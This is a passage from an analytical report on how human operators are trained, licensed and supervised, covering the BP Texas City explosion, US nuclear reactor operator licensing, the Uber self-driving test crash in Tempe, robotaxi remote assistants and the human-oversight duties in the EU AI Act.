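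The records show that operators regularly departed from the start-up procedure and had a sensible reason to, so better discipline might not have been the answer. The liquid level tended to swing wildly during start-up, and a level that was too low could damage the furnace. The operators understood this danger but not the danger of a high level, and BP's training covered neither the consequences of overfilling nor how to respond. Managers meanwhile certified the procedure as up to date every year.

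The paperwork for the last start-up also set a poor example for trainees. A trainee initialled the step confirming that staffing was adequate, although nobody had discussed staffing. He told investigators that he had signed off many steps on his trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. A supervisor had initialled the alarm checks as complete after telling technicians there was no time to finish them.

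The Board's account is therefore more convincing, but it does not prove that better training would have prevented the explosion. A device that automatically cut off the feed when the level got too high would have been more dependable than any operator. Training also had little to do with the number of deaths, since everyone killed was a contractor in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

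BP had chosen to depend on its operators. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told the head of refining that they would rely on people where possible instead of buying new hardware. They acknowledged that this left less margin for human error and would require investment in "human infrastructure", but the training department had already lost half its budget.

### Changes after the explosion

The federal workplace safety agency fined BP $21 million, its largest fine at the time, and a settlement required outside audits of process safety at Texas City. BP also set up the Baker Panel at the Board's urging. In January 2007 the panel reported serious weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries and made ten recommendations, including one to develop knowledge and expertise in process safety. The Board's chairman said BP had cooperated fully and expressed a strong desire to improve, according to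 CBS News.

In December 2005, less than nine months after the Texas City explosion, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a start-up. Its outlet valve was closed and its newly installed level transmitter had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended adding another level indicator and repairing two pressure gauges, which would help operators notice a false reading. The incident happened too soon to be a fair test of any new training, but it suggests that control room staff at Whiting had not yet learned the most specific lesson from Texas City.

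The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the explosion's twentieth anniversary, says the Board referred to Texas City again when it investigated a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker Panel had criticised. One later accident cannot show whether BP's operator training had improved in the meantime. The recent record at Texas City cannot show this either, because Marathon Petroleum has owned the refinery since 2013.

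## The licensing of nuclear reactor operators

On 28 March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted within a few hours at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators on duty held federal licences, and candidates from their plant had scored above the national average in the licensing examination. Nobody died, but the accident led to a licensing system much stricter than the one the metro controllers in Boston and Washington worked under.

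### An examination that missed the emergency

A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The indicator on the panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically. But the gauge on the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, showed a high water level. The operators' training had stressed that this tank must never fill completely, so they cut back the flow from the pumps. They overrode an automatic system that was working correctly, which is the opposite of the common error of trusting such a system too much.

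A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported that October. It thought the operators' training might have been adequate for normal running but had paid too little attention to serious accidents. The simulator they had practised on could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, as happened that morning. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made much the same mistake in 1977, but no clear warning had reached Three Mile Island.

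The Kemeny Commission also criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and operators. Candidates could fail the sections of the NRC's examination on emergency procedures and equipment and still pass on their average mark. The plant's good results were therefore weak evidence of how its operators would handle an accident.

### How a candidate gets a licence

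The current rules are in Part 55 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Operators' Licenses*, 2026). A licensed operator may handle the controls, and a senior operator may also direct the people who do. Before candidates can sit the examination, their employer must certify that they have completed its training and that it needs them in the job. They must have carried out at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or chain reaction, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room. A doctor must also find them fit. Training classes typically last up to 18 months, according to the NRC's examination manual, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021).

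The written examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics to emergency procedures, and another seven for senior operators. Operators have six hours and need at least 80 per cent. Candidates who apply directly for a senior licence have nine hours and must also score at least 70 per cent on the 25 questions specific to that job. Everyone must also pass the practical tests, however well they do on the written examination. This largely meets the Kemeny Commission's objection, although a candidate could still get every question about one emergency system wrong and pass.

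In the first practical test, the walk-through, new candidates perform 15 tasks, most of them in the control room or simulator and the rest out in the plant. Operators at many plants ask a colleague to check an action before they take it. Candidates may ask the examiner to do this, but the examiner only acknowledges the request, whether the proposed action is right or wrong.

The second practical test normally consists of two or three simulator scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, in which the candidate works as part of a crew. If a crewmate corrects the candidate's mistake, the examiner marks it as if it had not been corrected. Controllers in Washington, by contrast, could get help from a partner.

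NUREG-1021 also explains how to set a standard that a candidate can fail. For the standard "Start the pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch", examiners have to agree on a lower limit, because otherwise an operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. Washington's lenient fire scenario had a similar defect.

### Who writes the questions

NRC examiners or their contractors once wrote every licensing examination. Since 1999 the rules have let plants prepare the written examination and the practical tests, and supervise and mark the written one. The NRC must approve the questions and scenarios beforehand and confirm the marks afterwards, and it can choose to write the examination itself instead. Its examiners still conduct the practical tests.

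This arrangement combines the employer's knowledge of the plant with an outsider's judgement. Both are necessary, since NRC examiners may be so unfamiliar with a plant that candidates are asked, in the manual, to help them follow the plant's safety rules. But an employer that writes the questions can also train candidates to answer those particular questions. The NRC acknowledged that letting plants write examinations created weaknesses in independence, public perception and security.

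Its main remedy is to bar anyone with detailed knowledge of an examination from instructing, coaching or signing off the candidates. They may not even hint at which set of practice questions to study. Simulators need particular care because they save snapshots automatically, and a candidate who found one could see a scenario in advance. These precautions should prevent the kind of predictable test that Washington used.

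The separation ties up experienced instructors, however. Somebody asked the NRC how a plant could use the same instructor to develop the examination and teach the candidates, which suggests that not every plant has people to spare. The NRC's examiners also need practice. When the NRC let plants take over most of the writing, it committed in *NUREG-1021, Revision 8* to writing at least four examinations a year itself to keep its examiners proficient. Examiners who had never written a good scenario might struggle to spot the flaws in a plant's.

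### Keeping the licence

A licence lasts six years, covers only the plant it names and ends when the holder leaves the company. A plant therefore cannot borrow operators from elsewhere and put them straight to work the way the USS John S. McCain did with sailors from another ship. The NRC can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but only if it finds them qualified to operate the new one.

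To keep a licence active, operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before they can resume. These rules protect against skills fading from disuse, although a quiet shift counts as much as a difficult one.

Retraining is therefore continuous. Operators complete a requalification programme lasting up to two years, then promptly start another. Each programme includes a written examination, and operators also take a practical test every year. The standard programme covers losses of coolant and electrical power every year, and failures of automatic controls and nuclear instruments every two years. Operators can rehearse these events on a simulator, a type of training tool that BP declined to buy for Texas City.

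The company normally sets and marks the requalification tests. The NRC approves the programme and can inspect the tests or give them itself, but an employer short of operators has more influence over renewals than over first licences. Companies must keep each operator's answers until the licence is renewed, so an inspector can at least read the answers as well as the results.

### Two operators and two senior operators

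Licensing would do little good if a company could staff a shift with unlicensed people. In 1983 the NRC began requiring a minimum number of licensed people on shift at all times. The rule followed Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. Under 10 CFR 50.54(m), a plant with one reactor running needs two senior operators and two operators on site. A senior operator must be in the control room, and a licensed person must be at the controls.

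A company that cannot fill these posts cannot lawfully keep the reactor running, apart from brief allowances for unexpected absences. It has to treat a shortage of licensed operators much like the failure of a pump that the safety rules require. Because the company loses money every day the reactor is off, the staffing minimum gives managers a financial reason to train operators long before they are needed. Boston's metro, by contrast, could run trains with dispatchers whose certificates had lapsed until federal inspectors noticed.

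Companies need to start training reactor operators early. Classes take 18 months, and a candidate who fails must wait two months before reapplying, six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Trainees do not count towards minimum staffing while they learn. The company also needs enough licensed staff to release some for requalification training, so a plant needs far more than four for each shift.

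Overtime can cover some gaps, but another NRC rule generally limits operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days, so a plant cannot keep meeting the staffing minimum indefinitely by overworking the same few people. The rule allows waivers but is still stricter than Boston's. Plants can also request exemptions from the staffing minimum, as questions in the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* show.

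### Copied answers and sleeping crews

The new system started badly. In April 1981 the NRC examined operators at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which the company wanted to restart. Two shift supervisors cheated and were caught because their answers matched. The NRC re-examined the operators. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who heard evidence on the cheating for the licensing board, concluded in 1982 that others had cheated too, including on the company's own tests. The board accepted only some of his findings.

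The NRC's independence did not prevent the cheating, because someone still has to supervise the exam room. Those who cheated were supervisors, not beginners rushed through by a desperate manager, and their plant could not restart without licensed staff. An outside examination removes the employer's power to pass people, but it also gives both the employer and the candidates more reason to cheat when a great deal depends on the result.

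Part 55 now forbids any activity that compromises an examination, or would have done so if undetected, regardless of intent. Candidates who cheat can have their application refused or lose their licence. The rule also covers an instructor who reveals a question by accident, which probably matters more now that the plants write most of the examinations.

The US Navy trains and qualifies its own reactor operators outside this system, and it has had worse trouble with cheating. In 2010 it punished about a tenth of the crew of the submarine USS Memphis over cheating on a nuclear training examination. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors after finding that people at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing answers for at least seven years. Some were senior enlisted sailors who taught others. The comparison is only weak evidence for outside examination, because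 nobody knows how much cheating at civilian plants has escaped notice.

Licensed operators can also stop paying attention. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room staff had been sleeping on duty. A sleeping crew can meet the legal minimum and may have excellent examination results. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events suggests that an examination is a poor test of vigilance on an uneventful night, because something is bound to go wrong during an examination.

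### Lighter rules for new reactors

Pressure to loosen the system has grown with demand for new reactors. The NRC had already simplified its manual in 2021, cutting it from 605 pages to about 450 and merging a separate test of reactor fundamentals into the main examination, according to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021). In May 2025 an executive order directed the agency to overhaul its regulations. That December the agency set an expiry date for a minor section of Part 55 on legal interpretations, but it did not change the examination rules.

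The larger change is Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Congress had ordered a new framework in 2019. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that officials expect Part 53 to speed up and simplify licensing.

Part 53 divides plants into two classes, defined in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026). One is the "self-reliant-mitigation" plant, whose safety case does not depend on anyone acting to control an accident. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that these plants may use "generally licensed" operators instead of individually licensed ones. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions,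 so the NRC approves the training programme but does not decide whether each person is ready.

All other new plants still need individually licensed operators, but the company conducts the examination. The NRC approves the examination in advance, may attend it, and decides whether to issue the licence. The company also keeps all the records, whereas under Part 55 the NRC keeps the records of first examinations.

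Neither class has a fixed minimum crew. Companies propose how many operators they need, and the NRC approves the plan. For plants that depend on operators, the plan must be based on an analysis of the work people will do, according to the eCFR.

The case for these changes is fairly good. The old staffing minimum suited large reactors, and a site with several small ones might need a different number of people for reasons other than saving money. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), such a site would need an exemption under the older rules. If a reactor really does cool itself without help, an 18-month course on emergencies its operators cannot influence would waste instructors' time.

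The first objection to lighter training is that the safety analysis may not foresee every accident. The training and simulator at Three Mile Island had not prepared operators for the accident that happened. Part 53 itself allows for unforeseen emergencies. According to eCFR, if the plant's licence conditions do not adequately cover an emergency, a company may depart from them with the approval of a senior operator or a generally licensed operator. Someone with lighter training could therefore have to make one of the plant's least foreseeable decisions.

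A company may base its staffing plan on optimistic assumptions, as Metrorail did in Washington. The NRC can reject such a plan, but it must first find the flaw in the company's analysis, which is much harder than checking whether four licensed people are on site.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, also asked the NRC to delete the requirement to keep operators' examination answers, citing the Navy's practice of not keeping them. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) refused because it might need the answers for audits. The refusal was right because matching answers exposed the two supervisors at Three Mile Island. The Navy was also a poor example to cite.

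The NRC also kept its right to attend requalification examinations and the requirement that companies correct simulator faults promptly. Another commenter called a six-year licence overly burdensome for reactors that may run longer than that on one load of fuel. The NRC replied that the renewal checks the operator and has nothing to do with the fuel. It did relax some details; for example, Part 53 no longer specifies five practice manoeuvres at the controls, and companies can work out the number from an analysis of the job.

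The agency therefore resisted several requests that would have made weak training harder to detect. The lighter rules still seem easier to defend for plants that can do without their operators than for plants that need them, where the company now conducts the examination. The NRC's approval of the questions is a safeguard, but an examiner learns less from reading a scenario beforehand than from watching a candidate go through it. The reliability of these examinations will therefore depend largely on how often NRC staff attend.

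In April 2026 the NRC proposed separate rules for very small reactors (Acharya, 2026, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*). The agency had also scheduled a revision of Part 55 for that month (NRC, 2026, *The Future of Operator Licensing*).

### What pass rates and safe years can prove

A high pass rate would be weak evidence that the system works. Employers decide who applies, and they usually give candidates a trial exam near the end of the course, which lets them hold back the weakest. A high rate could therefore result from good training, careful selection or an easy exam. Similarly, a low rate might result from poor instruction or a demanding examiner. Operators at Three Mile Island had above-average marks, so even comparing operators' marks between plants may reveal little about how they would handle an emergency.

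Better evidence would come from following individual operators after the licensing examination. Independent assessors who did not know their examination scores could mark them in simulator emergencies they had never seen. If operators with higher scores did better, the examination would clearly be measuring something useful. The annual practical tests could supply part of this evidence, but employers mark most of them and operators keep training between tests.

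The operating record is more reassuring. No commercial reactor in the United States has suffered a core meltdown since 1979, a period of roughly 4,500 reactor-years, counting each reactor separately. If the true rate were one meltdown in every 1,500 reactor-years, the expected number would be three, but there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate much higher than that, but it is too short to distinguish a rate of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000.

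The record also cannot isolate the effect of licensing. After Three Mile Island, plants rewrote their emergency procedures, improved their control rooms and set up an industry body to inspect one another. Any of these changes might deserve more of the credit than licensing does. The record does not apply directly to reactors under Part 53 either, because they will have different designs, smaller crews and, in some cases, operators whom the NRC has never examined.

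## Safety drivers and remote staff for automated vehicles

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. For that job she needed an ordinary driving licence, three weeks of training from Uber and the approval of an Uber mentor, whereas a US nuclear reactor operator needs up to 18 months of training and a federal licence.

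The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that neither Vasquez's driving experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash. She knew what to do but was not watching the road, whereas the sailors on the USS John S. McCain did not understand their console.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The system first classified her as a vehicle, then over the next four seconds repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the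 road. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such emergencies, because a false alarm might make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no warning that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. Hard braking could no longer prevent this collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

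The Volvo's emergency braking might have saved her. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and left Volvo's system on, so the conflict could evidently be solved.

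### What the operator was doing

Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, and not to use their phones. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She did so 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked only afterwards.

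A television programme was streaming to Vasquez's phone throughout the drive, and the NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her. Vasquez disputed the NTSB's account, and the camera in the car did not show the phone in use. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but this was inconsistent with the tablet's records. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's messaging app on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's messages were part of the distraction, but she was still not watching the road.

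The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that the street lights lit her path well enough, although the road looks very dark in the car's video.

### Three weeks of training

Uber selected operators mainly on their driving records, which are weak evidence of how well someone can watch a car drive itself. In the first week, trainees learned the company's policies and got used to the car. In the second, they practised on a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which crossed away from crosswalks. They also learned the system's limitations and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the third week, they worked on public roads with a mentor, who then approved them or asked for more training.

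This training was better in one respect than the training at Larissa or Texas City, because the trainees rehearsed the kind of emergency they would later face. Vasquez had since completed the route 73 times with the system driving. She had also received a performance award from Uber for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

She could still respond when prompted, but nothing prompted her to look up for Herzberg. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and soon switched the system on again.

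Trainees on a closed course expect a dummy to appear and know that an instructor is watching, unlike operators on an ordinary night shift. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and each uneventful lap gave operators a little more reason to believe they could safely look away. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving, nine times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. A longer course would probably have made little difference, because operators can remember a procedure for months but must renew their attention every few seconds.

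The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains why an operator's attention might drift, but it explains less well why the programme was already streaming before the car reached a public road. The NTSB also described her longest look down, at 26.5 seconds, as deliberate. She might have behaved differently if a colleague had been beside her or if she had expected somebody to check the video.

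### One operator and an unwatched camera

When Vasquez started training in 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October that year, Uber merged the two jobs after fitting the cars with a tablet that made recording easier. The company told the NTSB that the change was an operational decision and let it run more test cars. Its Tempe centre had 254 operators for 40 cars, so Uber seems to have merged the jobs because it wanted to do more testing, not because it was seriously short of operators.

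The tablet simplified the work, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it. The second operator had also been a backup. A second operator busy with a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, but would probably have noticed the other operator watching television.

Uber's cars had cameras facing the operators. Uber said managers checked the recordings at random, but it could not document how often, and said they usually checked only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. With so few checks, the true number of offenders was probably higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

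Regular checks would not have needed many people. Reviewing five minutes of video a month for each of the 254 operators would have taken about 21 hours, or 80 minutes for each of the centre's 16 supervisors. If Vasquez often looked down for a third of a drive, five minutes of video would very likely have revealed it, but nobody knows whether that night was typical of her.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. It again put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and introduced annual recertification. New cameras sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The cameras are the most direct remedy for inattention because they monitor people during the work, although a person can face the road without paying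 attention to it.

State rules had not required any of this. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with an operator inside, and the NTSB complained in 2019 that other companies could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania's guidance, published after the crash, asks for two operators at speeds above 25 mph, or one operator with enhanced training. The guidance is voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied for permits and were using two operators.

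### One guilty plea

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. In the McCain case it had put the Navy's oversight first, presumably because the sailors, unlike Vasquez, lacked the knowledge to do their job.

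In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023). NHPR quotes her lawyer as saying that, with no second employee in the car, an accident was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

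The case for holding Vasquez responsible is stronger than the one against the station master at Larissa, who forgot a key. According to the NTSB, she broke a clear rule that she was able to follow. But other people decided to switch off Volvo's automatic braking, delay the alert and send operators out alone, and they faced no charges. Her conviction may deter other operators from using their phones, but Uber had dismissed nine people for this before the crash and the problem continued.

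### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Some automated cars carry a human backup, but many robotaxis now have no staff on board. When a driverless car cannot determine how to proceed, it requests help from a remote assistant, who looks at the situation and gives guidance while the software usually continues to drive. Answering requests is more manageable than watching a road for hours in case something happens, but it only works if the software detects in time that it needs help. Uber's system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a remote assistant to help.

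Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person, so if all the cars were in service, each could receive at most 84 seconds of help an hour on average. If only half were in service, the maximum would be just under three minutes.

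Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, refused to disclose this, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by his office. The average also hides the busiest periods. A power cut that disabled a city's traffic lights might leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, much as the station master at Larissa had to handle breakdowns and late trains in the same hour.

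### Licences, locations and delays

Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. The other six companies use only staff in the United States, nearly all of whom have US licences. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute, because road rules differ. That is a fair point, but a US licence would also be weak evidence that someone can do the job. Vasquez had one, and the driving test does not cover giving advice to software. A test on the road rules and unusual situations in the cities an assistant serves would be more valid. The report compares licences, locations and communication delays, but it does not describe how any of the companies trains or tests its assistants.

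The average delay in sending information one way between car and assistant ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. A car at 45 mph travels about five metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to someone steering it but less to someone advising it. Tesla says its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, but it did not disclose its delays. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says only its US-based Event Response Team may move a stopped vehicle. The delay figures exclude the time an assistant needs to understand a scene they have not been watching, which could easily be longer.

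These facts about staff come from the companies' own statements, and no regulator appears to have verified them. The companies also assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from an assistant. But according to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The safeguard can therefore fail, though one incident is not enough to establish how often.

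Markey's office asks whether the remote assistant had a US licence and whether a delay left them looking at an outdated picture, but it has neither answer. It calls overseas assistance risky without comparing the error rates of overseas and American staff. Waymo could settle the matter by publishing those rates.

### Rules in California and Britain

California's new regulations, released in April 2026, require companies to test with a safety driver before they test without one. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each phase. The rules also distinguish remote drivers, who drive the vehicle themselves, from remote assistants. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* says the rules set licensing qualifications, permit requirements and training requirements for remote staff. The distinction is useful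 because a short delay or a lack of driving practice is more dangerous when remote staff are driving than when they are assisting.

Land Line's list of the main changes includes no limit on vehicles per person, but it does include a requirement for communication links with a 30-second response time for police, firefighters and other first responders. This may work as an indirect staffing minimum, because a company with too few people will answer late and first responders will notice, though it does not show whether the person who answers is competent.

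California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is phasing in some of the rules, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). These notices could give the DMV evidence of mistakes that does not depend on companies reporting them, but it would also have to ask whether a remote assistant had advised the car to learn anything about remote staff.

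A separate California law allows fines of up to $10,000 when an automated vehicle holds up emergency crews for more than half an hour. From 2028 companies must also provide better operator support, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the companies pay the penalties. That gives them a financial reason to employ enough capable staff, whereas the prosecution of one operator in Arizona gave Uber no such reason.

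Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, a standard Uber's test car would not have met. When nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator, normally a company, must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act leaves the detailed licensing requirements to regulations and does not itself specify how many vehicles one person may oversee. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

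## What EU law requires of people who oversee AI

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, organisations that use AI to select job applicants, grade students or decide who gets credit will soon have to assign competent people to oversee it. Most of these people will be reviewers, who check an AI system's outputs or actions before or after they take effect. The Act describes in general terms what overseers need, and leaves their training and assessment almost entirely to the organisation they work for.

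The EU AI Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either listed in the Act's Annex III, such as systems for recruitment and critical infrastructure, or serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

### What the system must let people do

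Article 14 mainly binds providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is that overseers must be "enabled", as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
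- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Good design and a clear manual can achieve most of this. For example, if a recruitment system gives an applicant a score of 62, the reviewer needs to know whether that is a rank, a probability or something else. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly misread what their valve indicator meant.

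The item on automation bias is the weakest, because people can know that they tend to rely too much on a system and still do it. The Uber crash in Tempe showed that people who are enabled to oversee a system don't always do so.

### Competence, training, authority and support

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Listing competence separately from training is sensible, since the station master at Larissa had completed his training but could not yet cope with a difficult night. Authority matters too, because a reviewer who spots a mistake but cannot change the decision is in much the same position as the level-crossing guards near Tempi.

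Article 26 does not explain how much of any of these is "necessary". It sets no syllabus, examination, standard for trainers, recertification interval or ratio of reviewers to decisions, and it names no certifying body. The US rules for nuclear reactor operators specify most of these. Article 26(3) expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified.

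However, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so those instructions may become the closest thing to a training standard. A provider might demand a thorough course to limit its liability, or ask for very little training to protect its sales, since customers short of staff will prefer a system that needs less supervision.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act comes closest to setting a staffing minimum in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer, or is in a hurry, may just agree with it.

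The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is treated as disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. A police force could not drop the second check merely because it was short of staff, since it would need a law that allowed this. But a legislature might well accept a lack of staff as a reason for the exemption.

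### Later dates and older systems

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article.

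Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If the first unit of a system's type and model went on sale before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and apparently have no duty under Article 26. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long for many of them, but it gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

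The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery to a separate set of rules. The Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A factory may therefore get a machine designed for human oversight but have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, although other workplace safety law may require one.

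### A weaker duty on AI literacy

Until December 2027, Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, is the main rule in force about what people who review AI should know. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The original text, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

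The European Union justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The November 2025 proposal would have replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final text keeps a mild obligation.

The difference may be modest in practice. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, says in its questions and answers that even the old version did not oblige employers to measure what their staff knew. But under that version, an employer whose course taught people nothing could have been in breach, whereas now it can argue that the course was a measure. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act requires neither standardised training nor certification. It still advises organisations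 to keep records and run refresher courses, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

The sentence about individual levels applies only to Article 4. A deployer should not be able to rely on it under Article 26, which is about whether the particular people it has assigned are competent.

### Standards and guidelines in draft

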